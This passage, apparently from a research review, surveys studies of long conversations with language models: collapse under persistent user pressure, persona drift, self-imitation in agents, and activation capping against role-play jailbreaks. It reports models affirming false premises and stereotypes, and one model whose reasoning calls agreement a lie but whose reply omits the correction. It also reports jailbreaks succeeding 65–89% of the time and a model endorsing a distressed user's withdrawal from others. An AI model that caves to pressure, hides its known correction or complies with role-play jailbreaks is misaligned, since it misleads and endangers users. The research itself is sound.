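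*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, gives better evidence about persuasion. One model plays a sincere but mistaken user and answers each of the tested model's replies with a one-sentence challenge, for up to 25 rounds of one user message and one reply each. Half of the 200 opening questions assume something false and half assume a stereotype. Another model scores how firmly each reply holds the correct position. The conversation ends early if the tested model collapses, meaning that it asserts the false premise or the stereotype as a general truth. Apologizing or dropping the subject doesn't count as a collapse.

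The table gives the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by each round. The first-round figures represent questions that the model got wrong before any pressure.

| Model | False facts, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 | Round 20 | Round 25 | Stereotypes, round 5 | Stereotypes, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
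| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 37 | 57 | 70 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 17 | 44 |

These rates are far higher than those in the repetition experiment, although the models are newer. Most of them can't be compared directly, because one study counts replies and the other counts conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception because it affirmed a false statement only four times in total, so at most 4 of its 100 conversations contained any affirmation after 50 repetitions. Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed in 74 of 100 conversations within 25 rounds of argument. The questions in SPINE are harder, and Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which could bias its score. But these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

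To find out what made the pressure effective, Tang and colleagues varied the simulated user while testing DeepSeek V4 Pro on the false facts. By round 5, 20% of conversations had collapsed when the user sent four prewritten follow-up messages, 33% when the user adapted to each reply but was limited to four kinds of argument, and 50% when the user adapted without that limit. DeepSeek got 8% of the questions wrong at the start of the main test. If its initial error rate was the same with the prewritten messages, pressure caused about 12 percentage points of the collapse rate with those messages and 42 with the unrestricted adaptive user.

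The script ended after round 5, so it isn't clear how much more effect further fixed messages would have had. It also used different messages rather than repeating one. SPINE can't test repetition because its instructions forbid the simulated user from making the same argument twice.

The closest thing to repetition in SPINE is flat disagreement, in which the user restates the claim and says that the model is wrong, without giving a reason. The model's position weakened in 21.6% of the rounds with flat disagreement, compared with 20.0% for fallacious logical arguments and 44.3% for emotional appeals. Appeals to pity were the most effective, weakening the position in 80% of rounds about false facts. Restating a claim may therefore work as well as giving a bad argument for it. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and it may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's position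 was already weakening.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered only 27% of a set of knowledge questions correctly under sustained misleading persuasion. Rodriguez and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely gave in to repetition, but here too the two studies used different questions.

Models may also give in well before repetition could have an effect. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers objected to correct answers about the climate. All 15 models gave up a significant share of these answers, mostly at the first objection. A test with a single objection would have caught most of those failures but missed most of GPT-3.5's failures under repetition.

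### Whether the models weaken over time

Tang and colleagues conclude that collapse rates increase with conversation length. But the totals in the table are cumulative, so they can only increase, because a collapsed conversation stays collapsed. Drift would require a rising hazard, meaning that conversations that haven't yet collapsed become more likely to do so as they get longer. Most of the models don't show this.

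In rounds 6 to 10, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in to a false fact in 34% of the conversations in which it had held firm until then. This rate fell to 21% in rounds 11 to 15 and to 7% in both rounds 16 to 20 and rounds 21 to 25. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell from 52% to 20% over the same rounds. The questions on which the models were weakest dropped out first, so these declines don't mean that the models grew more resistant.

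Gemini 3.1 Pro differed in that its chance of collapse per round roughly doubled, from 15% in the first five rounds to 32% in the next five. About half of the conversations it started correctly had collapsed by round 5, and 86% of the rest collapsed by round 10. Mixing easy and hard questions can't produce a rise, so either Gemini's position weakened or the user's pressure grew stronger. The pressure could have grown because one of the available tactics, complaining about having explained the same thing several times, only makes sense later in a conversation.

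The Olmo 3 7B experiment is a rough check on the effect of length. Because this model can't read long inputs, the researchers gave it and the simulated user only the ten most recent turns, so its context stopped growing partway through. Its hazard still stayed about level, with 30%, 33% and 35% of the remaining conversations collapsing in rounds 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20. The later collapses therefore can't have come from an ever longer context, and the added opportunities to fail are enough to explain them.

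The collapses don't look like text loops either. Randomness in choosing tokens removes most loops, but DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed in 91% to 93% of conversations at all four temperatures tested. In 76 of its 92 collapses, its written reasoning still contained the correct fact, so the model hadn't lost the information. In one conversation about traffic lights, it wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a correction, but its reply left the correction out.

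Another Olmo model, the version without post-training, did produce something like a loop across rounds. The researchers had prompted it to behave like an assistant, and it often settled into one fixed reply. A repeated reply that still stated the correct position counted as holding firm, so this model had the lowest collapse rate of all on stereotypes, at 8%. Tang and colleagues recognized the problem and excluded the model from their later analysis.

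SPINE's stereotype questions are its most relevant to safety. All the commercial models resisted stereotypes better than false facts, and Tang and colleagues attribute this to training that penalizes stereotypes directly. But a model could give discriminatory advice without endorsing the stereotype as a general truth. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 41 of 100 conversations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 8.

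### Removing the model's own replies

If a model's earlier replies make its later ones worse, removing the earlier ones should help. Huang and colleagues tested this on 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds, using GPT-5.2 and three smaller models. They compared the full history with shortened versions and had GPT-5 judge the answers. One version replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, one replaced it with the placeholder "[Response provided]", one kept only the latest exchange, and one deleted the whole history.

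With summaries, the answers were about as good as with the full history, or better, for three of the four models. They were also about 25% shorter, because models given their old replies in full tended to repeat them. Quality dropped modestly with the placeholder and much more when everything was deleted. So a model needs some record of what it has said, but usually not the exact words.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from 103 school math problems that the user revealed a piece at a time. Laban and colleagues had found that models do much worse when a problem is given this way than when it is given in one message. Replacing the model's earlier replies with placeholders recovered part of the loss. Where this helped, Huang and colleagues found that the full history had often misled the model. For example, a detail it had invented in an early reply could carry through to the final answer.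 In another case, a flawed argument led it to decide that the problem was impossible.

The recovery was only partial, so the model's own replies weren't the whole cause. Removing the replies also shortened the context, but the same researchers' filler experiment and Li and colleagues' "Acknowledged" experiment both suggest that length mattered little.

In most of these comparisons, the replies treated as the model's own actually came from the chatbot in the original conversation, such as an older GPT-4 model. When the researchers gave each model its actual replies, the placeholder often did as well as the full history. Models seem to accept any text in the assistant's turns as their own. For example, GPT-5.2 once apologized for having written "unrelated garbage text" after the researchers had replaced its earlier replies with encyclopedia text.

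None of these conversations was chosen for being monotonous, so the result may not carry over to ones that are. In the 50-repetition experiment, GPT-3.5's earlier replies were mostly correct rejections. Removing them would take away errors in some conversations but good examples in many others, and the model might agree with the user more often. Rerunning that experiment with placeholders instead of the replies would show which effect is stronger. If GPT-3.5 still agreed with 18 of the 100 statements at the fiftieth repetition, its own earlier replies could hardly be the main cause of the agreement.

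Removing errors from the history can also backfire when the model has been acting on something outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the main experiments on self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors after seeing its own, used invented histories that weren't connected to any environment. If an agent has damaged a file, deleting the mistake from its context doesn't repair the file, and the agent no longer knows what went wrong. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers deleted a failed step and let the agent try again. The agent repeated the failed action more often than under any other condition and was no more successful at the task.

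### One simple step, repeated

In the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the model gets a list of five-letter words with a number for each. Every round, the user names a word, and the model adds its number to the total. The user never tries to persuade the model of anything. Most of the models tested were almost perfect in the first round, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 rounds in more than half of its runs.

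An average accuracy of 95.5% per round would produce that result, so the result alone isn't evidence of drift, unlike the fall in per-round accuracy. Larger models lasted longer.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions reasoning models could do in a single reply. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Repeating a dull step many times is therefore not enough on its own to make these models fail, but doing the steps in one reply is different from doing them over 2,100 messages.

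How long a model stays accurate depends heavily on the type of step. Serval's counter stayed correct over far more steps than his running sum. He explains that the counter only had to go up by one, while the sum required a lookup and an addition with two-digit numbers. He also cites a 2026 study by Pai and Xian in which a model worked through 196 tool calls, each depending on the one before, and lost track of the round number when it couldn't write it down. Serval's model wrote out its counter in every reply. The counter's task was at least as monotonous as the sum's, so if repetition were the main cause of errors, the counter should have failed as well.

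Serval found that breaking up the monotonous run with blocks of other text harmed the counter far more than the processing of individual records. A length-matched control could have the same problem. If its varied messages make the model lose its place, the model will do worse in the varied conversation than in the monotonous one, and the comparison will hide any harm from repetition.

### Self-imitation in long-running agents

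In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta gave two models four simple tasks that were repetitive even though the right action kept changing. In one, the agent had to consume a resource no faster than it regrew. In another, it had to keep a randomly fluctuating quantity near a target, and a third task had two such quantities. In the last, it had to divide its effort between two goals, each with diminishing returns. At every step, the agent received the current numbers and its rewards as text, then chose how much to consume.

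Both models largely succeeded at keeping one quantity near its target. With two quantities, they often did well for a while and then kept increasing one of them, even though the rewards fell once it passed the target. One model consumed more at each step. In the task with two goals, both models frequently pursued one and neglected the other. A hint about balancing the two helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure. Some runs went well to the end, but once a model went wrong, it usually didn't recover.

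In the resource task, one model let the resource build up and then consumed too little, often alternating between the same few actions for no good reason. The same thing happened in the task with two goals. Pihlakas and colleagues call this self-imitation drift. They suggest that the model increasingly predicts its next action from its recent actions instead of its instructions, so a habit that worked early in the run continues after the situation has changed.

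The context was still far from full when these failures began, so the models hadn't lost their instructions. Length could still be a cause, since accuracy in the running-sum task also fell long before the context was full. Repetition may have been necessary for the failures, but it wasn't sufficient, because the models managed to keep one quantity steady, which is about as monotonous as keeping two steady.

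Self-imitation explains an agent that keeps alternating between two actions better than it explains consumption that grows at every step, unless the model was copying the increase itself. Pihlakas and colleagues propose other explanations for the growth, including a tendency to maximize a single goal when confused and a shift in the model's internal activity that resembles boredom or fatigue. They didn't measure internal activity, so the comparison with boredom is speculation. Researchers could test self-imitation by replacing the agent's recent actions with different ones that leave the quantities at the same levels. If the agent then stopped alternating, copying would be the likely cause.

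Pihlakas and colleagues also cite two experiments with similar results:

- In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens per run. Each job, such as placing an order or setting a price, was simple. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off the rails, for example by forgetting orders or falling into "meltdown" loops. These failures had no clear connection to when the context filled up.
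- Seungpil Lee and colleagues had models play slot machines. When the models could choose their own bets and targets, they went bankrupt much more often. Playing the same game over and over doesn't explain that increase, because the models were gambling repeatedly with or without this freedom.

In all of these tasks, the agents' actions changed their situation. An agent that has ordered too much stock faces a harder problem at the next step, and its later mistakes may come from that problem rather than from the repetitive record in its context. To check, researchers could give a fresh copy of the model the same stock and instructions without the history. If the copy also made the mistake, the history would not be the cause.

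## Experiments on persona over many turns

A model can stay factually accurate through a long conversation and still change how it presents itself. Researchers have looked for such changes in answers to fixed questions, in the model's internal activity and in ratings by other models. The results of these methods don't always agree. Most experiments vary the topic or the instructions rather than how repetitive the conversation is.

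### Fading attention to the instructions

In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt (instructions that a developer places at the start of the context), such as "Always reply in French." Afterwards they went back to each round, replaced the simulated user's message with a probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had a short program score the new answer. For the French prompt, the program estimated how much of the answer was in French.

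In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 70B, one acting as the chatbot and the other as a simulated user, the chatbot gradually followed its own prompt less and began to follow the other copy's prompt instead. Its persona also faded when the simulated user had no persona, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers suspected that the model was paying less attention to its instructions. When a model writes a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens so far. If a head spread this weight evenly, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of it in a 1,000-token context and 1% in a 20,000-token context. But real heads favor some tokens over others. If a head gives each token of the prompt $w$ times as much weight as any other token, the prompt's share of the 20,000-token context is

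$$\frac{200w}{200w + 19{,}800}$$

which is 1% for $w$ = 1, 9% for $w$ = 10 and 50% for $w$ = 100. A long context therefore weakens the prompt a lot in some heads and much less in others.

In one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, the system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues note that this shows only that attention and persona fade together. They also built a method that gives the system prompt extra attention while the model runs, and it balanced persona stability and task performance better than two alternatives. This result gives their explanation limited support, because extra attention to the instructions would probably strengthen the persona whatever had weakened it.

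Attention to the prompt fades as the conversation gets longer, and a hundred copies of a message lengthen it as much as a hundred different messages of the same size. However, the mathematical part of the paper suggests that variety also matters. In a simplified model, the chatbot's own words stay within a narrow range of directions in its internal space, and unfamiliar words from the user widen that range. A repeated message would add no new directions after its first appearance, so a monotonous user should cause less drift than a varied one. The eight-round conversations don't test this prediction, because the simulated users chatted freely.

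### A direction for the assistant persona

*The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) examines the persona a model has without any instructions, and measures it from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The researchers needed access to these activations, so they used three models with downloadable weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They drew up 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five prompts for each, and had the models answer 240 questions under every prompt. After discarding answers in which a model hadn't taken on the role, they averaged the activations over each role's remaining answers. They did the same for answers that the models gave as themselves. The axis is the difference between the two averages,

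$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over all the roles that a model fully played. To place a new reply on the axis, the researchers average its activations and project them onto $v$. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the averages were (3, 1) for the assistant and (1, 1) for the roles. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A reply with average activations of (2.5, 4) then has a projection of 2.5, fairly close to the assistant's 3. Its second number makes no difference, even though it is far from either average.

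Two checks suggest that the axis captures something real. When the researchers looked for the main way the roles differ, they found a similar direction in all three models, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the evaluator end. Pushing the activations along the axis also changed what the models wrote. Qwen normally gave its real name when asked for it while acting as a debugger. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

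### Topics that moved the models

All three models kept a stable persona in coding and writing conversations but drifted in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This pattern held whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

Messages that kept a model near the assistant end were typically small, well-defined tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and practical how-to questions. Much monotonous work consists of these, which counts against monotony as the main cause of persona drift. Models moved away from the assistant end when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings or describe their experiences, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful.

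The latest message also seemed to matter more than the history. The content of a user's message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Some of the movement may therefore not be drift, since a model might answer a despairing message the same way if it opened the conversation. Researchers could test this by sending the late messages in fresh conversations and comparing the projections.

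In one case study, routine questions even moved a model back toward the assistant persona. The researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its activations moved far from the assistant end and it answered unethical requests. After harmless how-to questions, its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in half of the attempts. This is a single conversation, but if dull questions eroded the assistant persona, one would expect the opposite.

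These conversations lasted at most 15 turns, though, and a natural conversation about code is far more varied than 200 requests to label a review. The result makes it unlikely that practical tasks in themselves move a model away from its persona, but near-identical tasks might still do so over hundreds of turns.

A model that has moved away from the assistant end of the axis is more likely to give harmful replies. In another test, the researchers gave models a role and an unrelated question, followed by one of 440 harmful questions. The first reply's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

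### Limiting the activations

If leaving the assistant's region makes harm more likely, keeping the activations inside it should help. The researchers call their method activation capping. With $v$ scaled to length 1, it replaces each activation $h$ by

$$h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. If $\tau$ is 2, a projection of 1.5 rises to 2, while one of 2.5 stays as it is. The researchers set $\tau$ close to the average projection of normal assistant replies and applied the limit in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

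The researchers tested capping on 1,100 attacks that tell a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised the scores slightly. But the researchers used these same tests to pick the best of many settings, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. Without capping, such attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave more than a quarter of them working.

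The attacks take effect at once, so this experiment provides little evidence about gradual drift. The evidence for long conversations comes from a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the user's messages with the limit in place. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and withdrew from other people. The unmodified model eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, while the model with the limit recognized signs of serious distress and suggested contact with others.

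Other researchers have since tested this kind of conversation more systematically. In *CoMPASS* (2026), one model tries to draw another into a parasocial relationship, a one-sided emotional attachment. The benchmark covers eight recent models in 800 conversations of up to 12 rounds, with four simulated users and five patterns of escalation. *Best Friends, Not Forever*, a July 2026 study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cited in *RealCompanion* (2026), evaluates persona collapse and behavioral drift in AI companions over longer periods. Companion chats can repeat the same greetings and reassurances every day, but *CoMPASS* varies the user's character and tactics rather than the amount of repetition.

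### Persona in real coding sessions

Ding and colleagues found in *ContextEcho* that coding sessions can change a model's persona. Using a method called snapshot-then-probe, they ask each probe question in a throwaway copy of the session, cut off at a chosen point, and again after filler text of the same length. A judge model scores each answer from 0, for a personal claim with no hedging, to 3, for a typical assistant's answer. The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average after the session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after the filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83.

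The broadest comparison tested 23 models from ten organizations on one session with 1,242 user turns. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the models. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no drift. Neither a model's developer nor its use of reasoning before answering predicted the size of the gap. All the models read a transcript that a Claude model had written, so some may have been imitating Claude's manner instead of losing their own.

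The drift also appeared early. The table shows the gap for four Claude models at different points in the session, where a step is one message from the user or the agent. Most values are uncertain by about 0.4 either way.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
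| Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

A session hasn't had time to become monotonous by step 1 or step 25. If hours of similar debugging wore the persona down, the gap should keep growing, but it barely does. Across the full set of 57 sessions, donated by 29 people, the gap was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. The models usually read only about 30,000 characters of the history, so their contexts didn't keep growing, but the gap didn't grow when Ding and colleagues supplied the complete histories either. It also changed little when the coding software compressed the context, which happened 169 times across the sessions.

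The measured drift depends on the judge. Across all sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.17 when scored by the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, −0.12 when scored by another judge, and 0.04 by the consensus of five judges. The ranking of models is more reliable, since every judge's scores showed larger gaps for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Newer models differ just as widely. In a September 2026 test, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and near zero for GPT-6.

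The changes don't amount to a loss of identity, since questions such as "Who are you?" produced almost no gap. Factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" produced none in 21 of 22 models. The largest gaps were for questions about the model's relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?", and about its tastes and experiences as a programmer. Some practical effects could be measured without a judge. When asked for a single command with no introduction, four Claude models broke the format more often after the real session than after the filler, by 18 to 53 percentage points. These results don't show that refusals weakened, and Ding and colleagues warn against treating their measurements as evidence about safety.

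### Whether the two studies conflict

*The Assistant Axis* found coding conversations stable, while Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions. The two studies had two models in common. Llama 3.3 70B was stable in both, with a drift gap of −0.03. Qwen 3 32B stayed within its normal range while discussing code in *The Assistant Axis*, but Ding and colleagues found drift in all 57 sessions, with an average gap of 0.47. They used a different judge for Qwen, so the size of its gap isn't comparable with the others, though its direction is clear.

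The studies may disagree about Qwen because they measured different things. *The Assistant Axis* projects the replies a model gives during the coding conversation, while Ding and colleagues interrupt the coding to ask a personal question. A model can write code normally and still answer differently when asked about its favorite language. Personal questions also resemble the messages that moved models away from the assistant end in *The Assistant Axis*, so they may reveal a difference that does not appear in replies to coding questions.

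The sessions also differed, because a simulated user discussing code for 15 turns doesn't produce the file contents, error messages and tool results that fill a real session. Real transcripts also contain many replies in the confident style of a coding agent, which a model could copy when it reaches the probe.

Ding and colleagues tested how the two measurements are related by pushing Qwen's activations back toward the assistant end of the axis after a coding session and asking the probe questions again. The projection recovered, but the judge's scores did not, and if anything they fell. This suggests that the axis and the probes measure partly different things. The experiment isn't a full test of activation capping, though, because it changed activations in only one layer, and *The Assistant Axis* reports that capping had useful effects only when it covered several layers.

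One study found no substantial drift over short coding conversations, and the other found drift so early that repetition could hardly have caused it. Neither result is evidence that repetition causes drift. Both are consistent with drift depending mainly on content, whether that is an emotional message or a page of agent output.

### Self-descriptions and behavior

Probe questions can miss a change in behavior because they remind the model of its persona. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, January 2026) compared what models reported about themselves with how they came across. Seven models played people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or had no persona, and described a typical workday over 18 turns. At turns 6, 12 and 18, each model filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire about itself, and three judge models rated its messages without seeing the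 instructions.

Self-reports for the high-symptom persona barely changed, going from 28.2 to 28.4 on a 36-point scale, while the judges' ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. For the moderate persona, self-reports didn't change and ratings fell by 2.4 points. So the models could still apply their instructions to a questionnaire, but showed less of the persona in what they wrote. If fading attention explains this, it affects behavior long before it affects recall.

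The size of the decline depended on the model. For the high-symptom persona, ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ratings for the low-symptom persona and for models with no persona rose slightly, but they started too close to the bottom of the scale to fall much.

The simulated partner was deliberately dull, offering no opinions and asking only simple follow-up questions. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this could have suppressed the persona by giving the models little to react to. But every conversation had the same kind of partner, so the experiment can't show whether a livelier one would have prevented the decline. The researchers also suggest that the topic may have moved away from situations where symptoms would show, or that judges may rate long transcripts differently from short ones.

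A similar gap exists in the coding sessions, where models identified themselves correctly but expressed more personal preferences. Researchers who only ask a model who it is, or whether it still follows its rules, could miss most of the drift in monotonous conversations.

### When reminders help

Ding and colleagues inserted either a reminder or an unrelated exchange of the same structure, to separate the effect of the reminder's content from the effect of the interruption. The reminder, called an anchor, told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a bare command. The unrelated exchanges contained requests for things like unit conversions or short headings.

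Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 out of 3 on the probes with no insertion, 1.90 to 2.16 after the unrelated exchanges, and 2.91 after the anchor. Interrupting the session therefore accounts for between a quarter and a little under half of the anchor's improvement, unless the demand for terse replies in those exchanges also had an effect. On a separate test of strict output formats, the unrelated exchange raised the pass rate from 82% to 89%, about as much as the anchor, which raised it to 90%.

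The anchor is only about 78 tokens long, roughly 1% of the context in these tests. A 200-token prompt in a 20,000-token context has the same share, so an instruction can still work when it makes up little of the context. The anchor was still effective about 100 messages later, while the effect of a reminder of the session's original goal had faded by then. But the anchor nearly gives the model the right answers to the probes. A model that has just been told it has no aesthetic preferences will presumably deny having a favorite book, even if the rest of its persona has drifted.

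*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) tested when to prompt a model to keep its persona. Four models played students with high or moderate ADHD symptoms telling a friend about their school day. The 1,200 conversations each had 28 turns, half of them from the student. After every four turns, four judge models rated only those four, which avoided having to judge an ever longer transcript. In some conversations, the student received a prompt after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, it received one only when its rating had moved by about 4.3 points or more from where it started. Each prompt either repeated the full persona or asked the model to remember it. In a final condition, another model wrote a tailored correction.

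The table gives the average ratings at the start and end, on a 54-point scale, and how much each method slowed the decline after turn 8.

| Prompt | First rating | Last rating | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona, when drifting | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
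| Short reminder, when drifting | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Tailored correction, when drifting | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Prompting after signs of drift had no clear advantage over prompting on a fixed schedule, even though students in the drift-triggered conditions typically received four or five prompts instead of three. By the time a rating has moved far enough to trigger a prompt, the drift has already happened. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better overall than giving the short reminder, though the difference was not clear for either symptom level alone.

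The effect of a prompt was brief. With the fixed schedule, ratings fell by about five points between checkpoints when there was no prompt, and hardly changed when there was one. Leins and colleagues removed each prompt after a single reply, whereas Ding and colleagues left the anchor in the context, which could explain why the anchor's effect lasted so much longer.

The tailored corrections had an advantage because the model that wrote them was given the judges' ratings and the target for each symptom, and the judges then scored the student on the same symptoms. The equilibrium model of drift predicts that ratings will settle, but without any prompt they kept falling until the end. This may be partly because a student who has finished describing a difficult lesson has fewer chances to sound distracted.

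*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a smaller study that compared 27 matched conversations, also found that frequent reminders may be unnecessary. Periodic grounding messages changed the judges' scores by 0.55 points relative to a control, on a scale from −1 to 4, but the study detected no difference between these messages and a persona description given once. With so few conversations, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

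### Refusals after 100 rounds

Losing a persona can make a model safer. In *Persistent Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues, an interviewer asked the character about itself. In others, the user made ordinary requests taken from real conversations, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten points and added test questions, including harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

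At the start, the characters complied with harmful requests more often than the same models did without a persona. As the dialogues went on, the characters refused more of these requests and approached the rate of the plain models. For example, Gemma 3 27B as Lestat answered a question about how to hurt someone when the question opened the conversation, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. The characters also became less faithful to their descriptions and more like the default assistant in style and measured personality. By the end, in an analysis of word patterns, 41% fewer features distinguished the characters from the plain models.

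So long conversations don't push models in one fixed direction. The characters drifted back toward the assistant, while in *The Assistant Axis* the model drifted away from its usual assistant persona. Safety rules that a developer adds in a system prompt could fade as the characters did, leaving only the refusals the model learned in training. The experiment didn't test such prompts, but its results make this reasonable to check.

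In the interview dialogues, the characters also refused harmless requests more often, so not all of the refusals were improvements. Gemma, playing a witch, gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show at the start, but after 102 rounds it refused, even though it called the show fictional. This increase didn't occur in the dialogues with ordinary requests.

The characters also followed instructions less well than the plain models, though they caught up on general instructions as the interviews went on. The quality of responses to ordinary requests first rose and then fell. It also fell for the plain models, so a fading persona can't be the cause. Larger models lost less of their persona, but models of every size lost some. Periodic reminders can also slow the loss. When *AI YOU Town* (2026) repeated the 100-turn test with reminders drawn from a stored memory of the persona, the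 characters stayed more consistent in style and knowledge than with only the original prompt and full history.

None of these persona experiments deliberately varied repetition. *The Assistant Axis* varied the topic, Ding and colleagues compared real sessions with filler, and the ADHD studies varied the persona, the model and the reminders. The nearest thing to a comparison of monotony and variety is in *Persistent Personas*, which used interviews that stay on one subject and ordinary requests that jump between many. Models stayed in character better in the interviews, even after Luz de Araujo and colleagues controlled for the number of tokens. They suggest that changes of topic may distract models from following instructions.

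The interviews may have preserved the persona better than varied requests of the same length because every question was about the character and so reminded the model of it, rather than because the conversation was uniform. To test whether staying on one subject helps, an experiment could compare the varied requests with 100 rounds of questions about tax law, which would be uniform but would not remind the model of its persona.

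## Conversations between two models with no human

When a person chats with a model, some of the variety comes from the person. When two models talk to each other, nothing new enters after the opening message, so any variety has to come from the models. Researchers don't impose monotony on these conversations, so the experiments mainly show how readily models produce it. They give less evidence about how monotony then changes a model.

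### Two models continuing each other's text

In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025), Mistral Nemo Base (12 billion parameters) continued a short seed sentence, Llama 2 13B continued Mistral's text, and the two alternated until each had written 25 passages. Neither version had been trained as a chat assistant. The 50 seed sentences came in equal numbers from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and a chatbot.

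In 35 of the 50 runs, the models became repetitive. One run began with train stations at night and ended in a list of places the narrator liked to go, including the local pharmacy, post office, library and bank. Some loops started early and others only in the last few exchanges, and loops occurred with every type of seed. Some of the 15 runs without a loop moved far from the seed, for example by switching abruptly to code or numerical data.

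Each model read only the other's latest passage, which was at most 50 tokens long, so the loops could occur without a long context full of copies. A repeated phrase only had to carry over from one passage to the next, and a passage could contain several copies of it, as the list of places did.

The 50-token limit also makes the result hard to apply to chats. It often cut a passage off mid-sentence, and the other model then completed the sentence, so the exchange was more like one text with two alternating authors than a conversation. Maiti and colleagues note that longer passages might change the pattern. They didn't let either model continue its own text alone, so it isn't clear whether having a partner made loops more or less likely.

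### Where different models end up

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (June 2026) defines an attractor state as a stable set of behaviors that conversations settle into regardless of topic. In each debate, two chat models argued opposite sides of one of 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms or the death penalty, for 20 turns. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. The abstract mentions seven models, but the methods section lists ten, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1.

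The researchers computed an embedding of every reply and subtracted the average for its topic, leaving mainly differences in how the models wrote. Debates between copies of the same model all started in a similar place, then moved toward a region typical of that model. This also happened when neither side had an assigned position. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions.

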